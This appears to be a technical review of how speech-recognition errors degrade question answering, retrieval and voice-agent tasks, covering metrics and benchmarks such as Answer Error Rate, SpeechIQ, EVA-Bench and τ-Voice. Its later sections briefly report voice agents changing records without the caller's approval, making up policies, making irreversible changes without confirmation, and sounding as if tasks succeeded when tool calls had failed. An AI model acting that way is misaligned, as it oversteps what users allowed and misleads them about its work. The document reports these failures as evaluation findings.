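**Similar-sounding word.** In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), 63.7% of the substitutions sounded partly like the original word and another 4.8% sounded identical. The other 31.5% did not sound like the original, probably because ASR systems favour a predictable, grammatical sentence over the sounds in the recording. These errors are hard to spot because they read well.

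An omitted word leaves nothing odd in the transcript for a reader or a program to question. If the lost detail was optional, an agent can still make a valid tool call without it. One example is the eye patient's answer that lost "just a bit gritty".

**Invented text.** An ASR system can write words that the speaker never said, sometimes because it picks up other voices. One of Jiang and colleagues' transcripts adds "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug, to a complaint about a sore ankle. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark text from seven ASR models that matched nothing in the audio. Depending on the model, 21% to 44% of transcripts contained invented text, but the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed, so ordinary rates would be lower. About half of the inventions were stock phrases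 such as "thank you" and "okay". Others changed the meaning, and some occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%.

**Lost tone of voice.** "Great, thanks" can be sincere or sarcastic, and a perfect transcript of it is the same either way.

No single measure detects all eight.

| Failure | Measures that tend to detect it | Measures that tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | LLM judges, task tests | Vector scores, especially on long sentences |
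| Number | Key-entity checks, LLM judges, task tests | Vector scores; key-entity checks that ignore units |
| Entity | Named-entity error rate, task tests | Vector scores, if most of the sentence survives |
| Intent word | Task tests, LLM judges | Named-entity error rate |
| Similar-sounding word | LLM judges, task tests | CER, which is low when the spelling is close |
| Omission | Deletion counts, LLM judges | Task tests that don't need the missing words |
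| Invented text | Insertion counts, CER | Named-entity error rate; WER, if the text is short |
| Tone of voice | Tests whose answer depends on the tone | Every score that compares transcripts |

WER rises for the first seven failures whenever a word changes. Vector scores can detect a negation in a very short sentence. When "it is lovely" becomes "it is not", *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) gives a word-based rate of 0.33 and a semantic rate of 0.67. The effect is much weaker in a longer answer. Ellis and colleagues report that the clinical transcript with "not so" instead of "not throat" still had a BERTScore of 0.966.

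Judges are also unreliable on some rows. Barański and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to find invented text in Whisper's transcripts by comparing them with the references. It flagged 63% of the affected transcripts, but only 30% of its flags were correct. A detector that used Whisper's internal vectors, without the reference, flagged 59% of the affected transcripts, and 54% of its flags were correct. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) recommends reporting a separate Hallucination Error Rate alongside WER because WER can hide invented text.

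### Misheard questions and failed searches

A wrong name is especially harmful when a system has to look something up. Many question-answering systems search a large collection for relevant passages before they answer, and Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, were among the first to test how recognition errors affect that search. They converted written questions to synthetic speech with a US accent and transcribed it with the ASR system wav2vec 2.0, at a WER of 20.7%. They then searched Wikipedia with BM25, which looks for passages that share words with the question, and with a dense retriever, which compares vectors.

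The dense retriever put a passage containing the answer among its top five results for 66.3% of the written questions and 41.9% of the transcripts. BM25's rate fell from 40.9% to 23.3%. Training the dense retriever on ASR transcripts as well as clean questions raised its rate on transcripts to 54.8%.

When four people from France, Greece, India and Russia read 700 of the questions aloud, WER averaged 39.6%. The original dense retriever succeeded on only 16.6% of these recordings, compared with 38.9% for synthetic versions of the same questions. The speakers' accents also differed from those of the synthetic voices, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from using real speech.

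Two of the researchers, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, later tested whether it matters which word ASR gets wrong. They measured a word's importance by how rare it is relative to the other words in the question. Search results got much worse as the importance of the misheard word rose. If ASR hears "who took the first steps on the moon" as "he took the first steps on the moon", the transcript still contains everything a search needs. Each level of importance used different questions, so this isn't a matched test, but it agrees with the SpeechEvalX result for names.

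Better ASR has made the losses smaller. In *SQuTR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 37,317 synthetic spoken questions in English and Chinese with their written versions. In English, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.3% on clean speech. BM25's ranking score fell by 8%, from 0.391 for written questions to 0.359 for spoken ones, and the best dense retriever's fell by 4%, from 0.669 to 0.645. Even with noise as strong as the speech, the losses were about 14% and 8%.

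These figures probably understate the problem, because Li and colleagues generated three recordings of each question and kept the one that ASR transcribed best. WER again predicted the order of the systems well. When five ASR systems supplied clean English transcripts to the best retriever, only two swapped places, and their WERs were almost identical (6.5% and 6.6%).

Transcription errors more easily break questions that need several facts. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) used synthetic speech in four English accents to ask questions such as which of two films had the director who was born earlier. In one question, Whisper turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay" when the voice had a Nigerian accent. The simplest search method then named the wrong film. A method that links names in a graph still found "Vijay" and got partial credit. When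 the system also rewrote its own search query at each step, it based the new queries on "Honourable Peter Vijay" and failed completely.

Across the whole test, the most elaborate method gave the best answers but lost the most to ASR errors. On the set of questions with the most names, its F1 fell from 0.645 with written questions to 0.450 with the Nigerian-accented voice, while the simplest method's fell from 0.468 to 0.331. Between 87% and 96% of the newly failed questions in that set contained a damaged name. Bao doesn't report how often the questions that still succeeded contained one, so these percentages don't show how much a damaged name raises the risk of failure. A program assigned the error types using simple rules, such as whether a phrase had capital letters.

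Bao checked the synthetic voice against 500 recordings of real Nigerian-accented speech. Whisper's WER was 28.9% on the real recordings and 17.1% on the synthetic questions. It got at least one name wrong in 52% of the real recordings that contained names.

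## Scoring transcripts by the answers they support

Question-answering tests usually depend on prewritten questions, which most recordings lack. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models* (Pulikodan, K and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the questions. Its measure, Answer Error Rate (AER), is the share of questions whose answer changes when a language model reads the system transcript instead of the reference transcript.

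### How Answer Error Rate works

Three language models share the work:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash reads the reference transcript and writes as many meaningful questions about it as it can.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers the questions from the reference transcript. In a separate call, it answers the same questions from the system transcript.
3. GPT-4o compares the two answers to each question and marks whether they mean essentially the same thing.

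AER = questions with differing answers / all questions

The third step needs a judge because two correct answers often have different wording. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) describes a grading program that at first only compared strings. It rejected "Oxygen therapy" when the accepted answer was "oxygen supplementation", and "thirty-two degrees Celsius" when it was "32 °C". This lowered the scores of cascades the most, because their answers were reworded more often.

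In one of Pulikodan and colleagues' examples, a speaker says that a magic powder for their wife, Margolotte, takes several years to make and is nearly done. There are eight questions about the passage, including how long the powder takes to make. Suppose an ASR system makes two errors in the 47 words, writing "seven years" for "several years" and "Margolott" for "Margolotte". WER is 2/47, or 4.3%. The judge should accept the misspelled name, but the answer about time has changed, so AER is 1/8, or 12.5%.

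Now suppose GPT-4o-mini describes the powder's implied nature as "rare" when it reads one transcript and "useful" when it reads the other. The ASR errors didn't cause this difference, but if the judge marks the answers as different, AER doubles to 25%.

### Results for 21 sets of transcripts

Pulikodan and colleagues tested five sizes of Whisper and two of wav2vec 2.0 on three English test sets. The correlations in the last column follow from their published figures.

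| Test set | Utterances | WER | AER | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS (read sentences) | 645 | 5.6–20.5% | 14.8–24.8% | 0.94 |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 250 | 2.8–8.7% | 25.4–30.1% | 0.83 |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 245 | 17.8–44.1% | 43.5–47.4% | 0.89 |

Pulikodan and colleagues stress that a lower WER doesn't always bring a lower AER, but within each test set the two mostly agree. They differ on the best system for LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli, where the large wav2vec 2.0 has the lowest WER and the large Whisper has the lowest AER. Whisper's lead in AER is only 1.0 point on LibriSpeech and 0.2 on VoxPopuli. With 250 utterances, the uncertainty would be about two points either way, even with eight questions per utterance.

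The disagreement between WER and AER is much larger across test sets. The best LibriSpeech transcripts have a WER of 2.8% and an AER of 26.4%. The smallest Whisper model's transcripts of FLEURS have a much higher WER, 14.8%, but a slightly lower AER, 24.8%. Lu and colleagues, who developed SITAR, make the related criticism that AER has no common scale for transcripts that fail on different questions.

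### Why the error rate stays so high

A WER of 2.8% seems too low to explain changes in a quarter of the answers. If the utterances average 20 words, there are about 0.55 errors per utterance, so at least 45% of the transcripts are perfect. For ASR errors alone to change a quarter of the answers, they would have to change almost half of the answers from the other transcripts, often with a single wrong word.

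A straight line fitted to the seven results for each test set predicts that, at a WER of zero, the AER would be about 11% on FLEURS, 24% on LibriSpeech and 41% on VoxPopuli. These estimates are rough, and the true relationship may bend near zero, but they suggest that much of the AER would remain with perfect transcripts.

Pulikodan and colleagues report no control in which GPT-4o-mini answers twice from the same reference transcript, so the share of AER that comes from the models' own variation is unknown. Other studies suggest it could be substantial.

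Nicholson (*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, 2026) sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature 0, the setting that should make its outputs most repeatable. The number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs, and slightly rewording the prompts raised this to 57%. The prompts were open-ended, such as a request for gardening advice, and any change of wording counted as a new output, so these rates don't measure how often the meaning of an answer would change.

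The judge's verdicts can also vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three language models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, running each model three times with the same settings. The models' agreement with themselves across runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance), was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Comparing two short answers is probably easier than checking a summary, and GPT-4o was not one of the three models.

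A control would measure this variation directly:

1. Keep the questions and have GPT-4o-mini answer them again from the reference transcript, in a separate call.
2. Have GPT-4o compare the two sets of answers, both of which now come from the same text. The share it marks as different is the baseline, f.
3. Repeat both steps several times to see how much f varies.
4. Repeat them with the reference in the system transcript's format, for example without capitals or punctuation, to see whether formatting alone changes answers.

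If speech errors and the models' own variation change answers independently, the share of answers that speech errors change is

s = 1 − (1 − AER) / (1 − f)

For the best LibriSpeech transcripts, s would be 8% with a baseline of 20% and 23% with a baseline of 5%. By this measure, the same ASR system would be nearly three times as good with the higher baseline. The basic control adds only two model calls per utterance, and evaluators can reuse the result for every ASR system they test on the same recordings.

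### Asking a language model to fix the transcript

Pulikodan and colleagues also tested whether a language model can repair a transcript without hearing the audio. They told GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct wrong, missing and extra words without rephrasing the sentence. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Transcripts | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli, Whisper tiny | 44.1% | 21.5% |
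| FLEURS, wav2vec 2.0 base | 20.5% | 11.6% |
| FLEURS, Whisper small | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| LibriSpeech, Whisper base | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| LibriSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.8% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o-mini lowered WER on all 13 sets of transcripts with an initial WER of 7.6% or more, and raised it on all eight with an initial WER of 6.4% or less. Gemini's results were similar, except that it raised WER on one LibriSpeech set from 4.4% to 26.9%, which the paper doesn't explain.

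Correction makes the choice of ASR system matter less. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 26 points to 11 on VoxPopuli and from 15 to 6 on FLEURS. On LibriSpeech it shrank from 6 points to 4, but mostly because the best transcripts got worse. The VoxPopuli gap before correction may be unusually large, since Lu and colleagues measured a WER of only 13.9% for Whisper tiny on that dataset.

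Some increases in WER are harmless. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), 37.1% of the transcripts that one model changed from perfect to imperfect had mismatches between contractions and their full forms, such as "don't" and "do not".

Other changes do real damage. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, split each change in WER into its parts:

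improvement in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / words in the reference

Gemini 2.5 Flash was given Whisper's transcripts of 284 English medical dictations to correct. Working from the text alone, it fixed 2.06% of the words but introduced slightly more errors than it fixed, so WER rose by 0.05 points. It added at least one error to 13.8% of the transcripts that had been perfect, although some of these were only differences in spelling. When the model also received the audio, it added errors to 6.9% of the perfect transcripts, and WER fell by 1.5 points. The instructions changed too, so the audio may not account for all of the improvement.

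Correction can also make an error harder to notice. Whisper transcribed the antifungal drug "oxiconazole" as "oxyconosol", and Gemini then changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid. WER didn't change, because one word was wrong before and after. But a pharmacist might have questioned the misspelling, whereas "oxycontin" looks like a real prescription.

Training a model for the task reduces the damage. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, training lowered WER from 22% to 19% on transcripts that contained errors and raised it by less than 0.6 percentage points on error-free transcripts.

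### SpeechIQ's three levels

AER as Pulikodan and colleagues define it needs a system transcript. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechIQ*, wanted a test for both cascades and speech language models. They took three levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning that educators use:

- **Remember** is verbatim accuracy, measured by WER. Speech language models have to produce a transcript for this part.
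- **Understand** is agreement of interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B reads the system transcript and the reference, and for each it prepares a one-word description of the background and a one-word summary. The score compares the model's internal vectors just before it writes each word and keeps the lower of the two similarities.
- **Apply** is question answering. GPT-4o writes three multiple-choice questions about each recording, with "None of the above" as a fifth option. Each system answers five times, and its most common answer counts.

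GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both answer each question from the reference transcript. If either model answers incorrectly, GPT-4o writes a new question. This removes many of the vague questions that could raise AER.

Wan and colleagues tested the systems on 800 recordings of financial meetings, parliamentary speeches and medical speech. The cascades in this table used Qwen2-7B to answer the questions.

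| System | WER | Agreement of interpretation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary cascade | 11.2% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| Whisper large-v2 cascade | 11.7% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Same, with GPT-4o correcting transcripts | 12.2% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| Salmonn (speech language model) | 14.7% | 93.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio (speech language model) | 20.0% | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (takes audio directly) | 20.9% | 95.3% | 96.6% |

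Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest WER of these systems and also the most correct answers. Qwen2-7B answered 95.1% of the questions correctly from Gemini's transcripts, more than from Canary's, which had about half the WER. GPT-4o's corrections raised WER slightly and improved the answers by only 0.2 points.

These results also make it seem less likely that transcription errors cause AER's high values. GPT-4o answered 93.3% of questions correctly from Whisper transcripts with a WER of 11.7%, so transcription errors lowered its accuracy by at most about seven points. On FLEURS, transcripts with a WER of 11.9% had an AER of 20.2%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the recordings differed and multiple-choice options can help a model recover from a damaged transcript.

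Multiple choice also allows lucky guesses. The speech language model Desta2 had a WER of 76.6% but answered 83.9% of the questions correctly. To investigate, Wan and colleagues looked for questions that at least half of the systems had failed. They checked 26 recordings by hand and found 17 questions that nobody could answer from the speech. On these, Desta2 chose an answer other than "None of the above" 12 times, while a cascade of Whisper and Qwen did so twice.

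The final SpeechIQ score standardises each level across the tested systems, combines the three and puts the result on a scale centred on 100, like a human IQ score. A system's score therefore depends partly on which other systems are in the test. Ten experts ranked the transcripts of ten models on nine examples, and their ranking correlated at 0.95 with SpeechIQ and 0.77 with WER. But the SpeechIQ scores used all the recordings, while WER used only the nine examples. When SpeechIQ was limited to the same nine, its correlation was 0.83, and its lead of 0.06 over WER is too small to mean much with only ten models.

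### Reasoning by voice and by text

The questions in AER and SpeechIQ mostly ask what a speaker said. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested harder reasoning with a benchmark called VERA. They adapted 2,931 questions from written tests of mathematics, web research, science, long documents and factual knowledge, rewrote them to sound natural aloud and converted them to synthetic speech. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 97.8% of 1,000 samples.

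| System | Mathematics | Average of five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, by text (low effort) | 74.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, by text (high effort) | 63.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o, by text | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-realtime, by voice | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| LiveAnswer, a cascade with GPT-5 | 59.1% | 27.0% |

GPT-5 scored 68.7 points higher than GPT-realtime in mathematics, while GPT-4o scored only 4.3 points higher. These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of voice, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

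LiveAnswer comes closer to a fair comparison, since GPT-5 does the reasoning in both cases. Another program transcribes the question first, and a smaller language model turns GPT-5's reasoning into a spoken explanation. This cascade scored 15.7 points lower than GPT-5 on mathematics, and Lin and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the spoken explanation. Having GPT-5 answer in writing from the same transcripts would show how much the transcription contributed to the gap.

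Later studies gave the same model each question as both speech and text. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), all four models did worse with speech, but the size of the gap depended on the task. On a set of reasoning puzzles, a cascade scored 7.5 points higher than the model did directly from speech and 5.3 points lower than it did from text. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) traced most of the gap to one puzzle, "web of lies". Without it, the gap for Phi-4 fell from 13.1 to 3.9 points, and a Qwen model did 1.9 points better with speech than with text.

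Harder reasoning can still widen the gap between speech and text scores. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that the average gap for Qwen2.5-Omni was 3.1% on ordinary benchmarks and 19.7% on reasoning-heavy ones. Training can narrow the gap, but its measured size depends on which text score is the baseline. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), Phi-4 scored 79.8% on speech after training, which beat its original text score of 78.4%. Its text score had also risen to 83.8%, so a gap of four points remained.

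### Errors that no question covers

Gu and colleagues' objection to task tests applies here too, since an error goes unnoticed if no question covers it. In *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for translation, where questions written without seeing the translation must cover every key concept to catch every error. SpeechIQ uses only three questions per recording, so it leaves most details untested.

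The argument that an application can tolerate errors that change none of its answers is good when the questions come from the application, such as real queries to a search service. It is weaker for AER, because a model writes the questions without information about the application's purpose. It fails for medical and legal records, because nobody knows in advance what a future reader will need.

An error that affects few questions can still matter. If it affects one question in 200, a test with eight randomly chosen questions would miss it about 96% of the time, but a service that answers 100,000 questions would get about 500 wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the questions are about, such as opening hours or drug doses.

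Scoring by answers can miss invented text, because the questions come only from the reference transcript and can't ask directly about something the speaker never said. In the consultation where ASR added "I take Metformin" to a complaint about a sore ankle, every question about the ankle could still get the right answer, but an agent checking for drug interactions would act on the invented sentence.

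Evaluators could catch more of these errors by letting the question writer see both transcripts. Fernandes and colleagues tried this with translations of novels, measuring how often the translation that experts preferred got the higher score. With GPT-4o writing the questions, this accuracy rose from 59.4% to 65.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 63.3% to 58.3%, and with Qwen2.5-72B it stayed at 64.4%. The question writers also tended to copy their "correct" answers from whichever translation came first, so Fernandes and colleagues had a model re-answer every question using the reference.

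Questions that target differences also find errors that the application could tolerate. They measure how faithful a transcript is, while the application's own questions measure how useful it is, so an evaluator who needs both should report them as separate scores.

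## Task success in voice agents and in live services

A voice agent that mishears a word can still recover by asking the caller to repeat it, reading it back, or finding that no customer has the name it heard. Wang and colleagues' joint call accuracy doesn't measure recovery because it covers only single requests. To measure it, evaluators let the agent hold a whole conversation and then check what it did.

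### Checking the database after the call

*EVA-Bench* tests voice agents on 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare staff administration and company IT support. A language model plays the caller and a speech synthesiser voices its lines. The caller has a goal, such as moving to a flight that leaves before 10 pm and costs less than a set amount, and a decision tree that settles any choice it might face. The agent listens, answers aloud and calls tools that read and change a small database built for that scenario. After the call, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. One wrong, missing or extra change fails the task, with no partial credit.

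The method depends on a reliable simulated caller. Language models check whether each caller kept to its goal and spoke its lines correctly, and the software repeats any call that fails this check. In a test of four systems, 12% of the calls needed repeating.

An agent can leave the database correct and still handle the call badly, so *EVA-Bench* sets two further conditions for a conversation to pass on accuracy. An LLM judge must find that the agent kept to its instructions and the facts it had, which the benchmark calls faithfulness. Another model, which listens to the audio, must find that the agent spoke names, codes and amounts correctly.

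These conditions make a large difference. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model, left the database in the correct state in 73.9% of conversations but passed only 46.7%. In about 27% of its conversations, it made the right changes but failed on something else. It almost always spoke the names and codes correctly, so most of these failures were in faithfulness. Across all the systems, common violations included changing a record without the caller's explicit approval and making up a policy.

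The faithfulness scores depend on an LLM judge, but the judge agreed with human linguists (kappa of 0.84) about as well as the linguists agreed with each other (0.74).

### Passing once and passing every time

The 12 systems in *EVA-Bench* were seven cascades, three speech-to-speech models like GPT-Realtime-1.5, and two hybrids that take in audio directly but use a separate synthesiser to speak. Each system attempted every scenario five times. This gives three pass rates:

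- pass@1 is the share of all attempts that pass.
- pass@5 is the share of scenarios that the system passes at least once in five attempts.
- pass^5 estimates the chance of passing a scenario five times in a row.

For the last of these, let pᵢ be the share of attempts that pass in scenario i, and N the number of scenarios:

pass^5 = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ⁵

Suppose one agent always passes 60% of the scenarios and never passes the rest. Its pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 60%. Another agent passes every scenario in three attempts out of five. Its pass@1 is also 60%, but its pass@5 is 100% and its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 8%. On average, a customer who calls once would do equally well with either agent. A business could send the requests the first agent can't handle to staff, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

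| System | Correct database | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 (cascade) | 60.9% | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |
| Scribe and Gemini 3 Flash (cascade) | 73.6% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (speech-to-speech) | 73.9% | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a synthesiser (hybrid) | 67.4% | 43.1% | 81.2% | 15.8% |
| Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 mini (cascade) | 46.5% | 21.0% | 44.8% | 6.2% |
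| Whisper and Qwen3.5-27B (cascade) | 41.7% | 20.5% | 51.8% | 3.3% |

The median gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was 44 percentage points. The cascade with GPT-5.4 had the highest pass@1 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the highest pass^5, but both leads were smaller than the uncertainty. A single benchmark run would not show how inconsistent all of these systems are.

### Key entities, language models and silence

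*EVA-Bench* also has an LLM judge pick out the names, dates and codes in the caller's speech and check whether the cascade's ASR system got each one right. Scribe got nearly all of them right, while the other ASR systems got between 59% and 78% right.

Across the seven cascades, accuracy on key entities correlated with task completion at 0.93. The cascades that got fewer than 70% of key entities right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. A plausible reason is that callers usually have to give a name or code before the agent may do anything else, so one wrong character could make the whole call fail.

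But the correlation rests on seven systems, and most of the ASR systems appear with only one language model. It can't separate the effect of hearing a code correctly from the effect of knowing what to do with it. The exception is Nova-3, the ASR system that the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini cascades share. Despite similar accuracy on key entities, the two differed by 14 points in task completion. That is more than the 10 points between the Scribe and Parakeet cascades, although Scribe was about 20 points more accurate on key entities than Parakeet. (The two Nova-3 cascades also used different synthesisers, so the language model was not the only difference.)

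Some failures had little to do with hearing or reasoning. In 381 of its 1,065 calls, the cascade with GPT-5.4 stopped responding until the call timed out. In 68% of those cases, the caller had just said fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct." This could happen even with a perfect transcript of the caller's speech.

An agent that goes silent can also appear to have misheard the caller. The cascade that paired Ink-whisper with Claude Haiku 4.5 verified the caller's identity in 65% of all calls but in 86% of the calls that finished properly. *EVA-Bench* concludes that much of the cascades' trouble with identity checks comes from calls that never finish. That is probably right, but the 86% figure slightly overstates how well the system verifies identity. Agents also went silent after callers spelled out codes, mostly during identity checks, so leaving out unfinished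 calls removes some of the hardest ones.

In a smaller test, task completion fell by an average of 10 points for the cascades when the caller had a French accent, while none of the speech-to-speech models had a significant loss of accuracy. The test used only one accented voice, so other features of that voice could have caused the drop.

### From text to clean speech to realistic speech

The benchmark *τ-Voice* (2026) measures how much worse an agent performs when customers speak instead of typing. It has 278 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, also scored by the final state of a database. According to *𝜏-voice*, a post by Sierra, which developed the benchmark, the tasks, tools, policies and scoring program are identical to those in an earlier test for text agents. In the clean condition, the caller has a single persona, takes strict turns and speaks without background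 noise. In the realistic condition, callers have varied accents, interrupt, and talk over street noise and a poor phone connection.

| Agent and condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, by text | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, by text | 54% |
| Voice agents, clean speech | 31–51% |
| Voice agents, realistic speech | 26–38% |

The best result falls 34 points from text to clean speech and another 13 points from clean to realistic speech, so most of the loss occurs without any added noise.

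Mishearing explains part of the gap. Even in clean speech, agents misspelled names when verifying customers, which blocks every later step. They also made irreversible changes without asking for confirmation and lost track of requests with several parts. The plain-language summary of *τ-Voice* attributes the gap largely to voice itself.

The text scores make that doubtful. Unlike GPT-5, GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, and it completed only 54% of the tasks by text, three points more than the best voice agent completed with clean speech. Much of the 34-point drop could therefore come from comparing a stronger language model with weaker ones.

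Sierra later reported that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. The last 29 points came in the final two months, with a speech-to-speech model that reasons before answering. The 67% appears to be a score for realistic speech, since subtracting those 29 points gives 38%, the earlier best in that condition. If so, a voice agent in difficult audio now beats GPT-4.1 working from text on the same tasks and trails the best text agents by about 18 points.

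The exact size of the improvement is less certain. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran *τ-Voice* in June and scored the same Grok model at 52.1%. It did not explain why its figure differs from Sierra's.

### Collecting one value exactly

Long tasks test hearing and reasoning together, so *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) isolates the step that often fails. Each of its 200 tasks is a short call in which the agent has to obtain one missing value, such as an email address, and save it. A program checks that the saved value exactly matches the correct one. Each task runs in ordinary conditions, with heavy noise, and with interruptions and restarts. The strict score counts only tasks that succeed in all three conditions.

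Four voice configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, passed between 14% and 41% of the tasks under the strict score. A text agent given the same job passed all 200, so the difficulty lies in the speech.

| Value to collect | Correct in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Identification codes | 25% |
| Postal addresses | 10% |
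| Email addresses | 8% |
| Medications | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow fixed formats, which limits what the agent could plausibly have heard. Medication names come from a fixed vocabulary too, but the agent doesn't have the list.

Agents often got the value wrong at first, in 42% of cases for Grok and 69% for GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting. They could have recovered, because the simulated caller spells accurately and corrects mistakes. Grok checked nearly every value with the caller, whether or not it was right. Google's and OpenAI's models checked about two-thirds of their wrong values and half of their right ones, so they were partly able to identify likely errors. But agents corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked. They often repeated the error or replaced it with another invented value.

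Ray and Barres then gave the agents a fixed procedure: ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct it, confirm it, and only then save it. This raised the strict scores to between 37% and 54% and made each call 21 to 28 seconds longer. Even with a patient caller and a strict script, about half the tasks still failed in at least one condition.

Errors accumulate when a call needs several values. If each value has a 77% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a call that needs three values has a 46% chance (0.77³) of getting them all right. The observed rate was 53%, so errors tended to occur in the same calls, as failures did in Rayner and colleagues' translation system. When the agent's software checked each value as it came in and allowed another try, the share of calls with every value correct rose from 64% to 82%.

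### How rarely evaluators check outcomes

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) surveys research on spoken conversation published up to October 2026. Only 13 of the 91 evaluation works it covers check external state, such as a database, or a record of executed actions, and 10 of those 13 use a simulated caller or environment. Of the 21 benchmarks that test whether an agent's tool calls or actions were right, 5 use real human speech. Only one of those five executes the agent's tool calls, against mock services. Others compare the agent's proposed calls with the expected ones.

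Recorded speech can't adapt when an agent asks for a spelling. Unless evaluators pay people to talk to the agent, they have to choose between real voices and a conversation that responds to it.

Checking only part of an action can also be misleading. Negi and colleagues examined a report on NemotronLabs VoiceChat, a speech-to-speech model. The model had an F1 of 82.5% for choosing the right tool, but only 33.0% of calls had exactly the right tools and all the right details. A reader who saw only the first score might think the agent was nearly ready for customers.

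The survey's counts are approximate. An AI assistant proposed many of the works and drafted their classifications, an author accepted them in batches, and no second person checked the screening. A paper that checked a database without mentioning it would also be counted as not checking one. The proportion that reported checking a database was also low (3 of 31) among the works with a peer-reviewed version.

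### Conversations closer to real use

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) examined 242 telecom and retail conversations with voice agents. ASR errors occurred mainly in names, order numbers, phone numbers, and email and web addresses. Telecom agents often misrecognized phone numbers that customers gave in exactly the requested format, which led to repeated questions and more transfers to human staff. Some agents failed to recover even when a customer spelled out a name.

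The conversations were almost certainly staged, though these problems look like ones from a real call centre. Each conversation came with an ideal version and a text version of the same exchange, and the researchers varied what the agent knew about the customer. The study doesn't give error counts, so it supports the pattern in *τ-Elicitation* without showing how common it is.

In the study, annotators and two LLM judges scored how often agents still reached the customer's goal after an ASR error. On the telecom calls, the baseline annotator's scores averaged 0.05 out of 1, compared with 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.32 for GPT-5. On the retail calls, the LLM judges' scores were about twice as high as the annotator's. Annotators disagreed with each other more on this score than on any other, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But evaluators who rely on an LLM judge may count failed recoveries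 as successes, an error that comparing databases would avoid.

People can make the same mistake about their own calls. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants spoke live with two unidentified systems about the same scenario, such as ordering takeout, and chose the one they preferred. The company also recorded whether each system made the correct final tool call. A version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranked first on preference but completed 74.6% of its tasks, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest success rate, at 94.7%. In some conversations, the agent sounded as though it had done what was asked when the tool call had failed.

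The success rates are far higher than in *τ-Voice*, partly because the models are newer and partly because the tasks are different. Artificial Analysis also leaves out conversations in which the participant strayed from the scenario, which an agent serving real customers would still have to handle.

### What simulated callers and call logs hide

Simulated callers are easier to deal with than people. The one in *τ-Elicitation* never volunteers information out of turn and confirms or corrects every value that the agent reads back. *EVA-Bench* acknowledges that its caller may hesitate too little and doesn't systematically interrupt. Its tools also never respond slowly or return partial answers, as real ones can. Simulators also introduce errors. In *τ-Voice*, reviewers attributed 10% to 21% of the failures they examined to the simulated caller and the rest to the agent.

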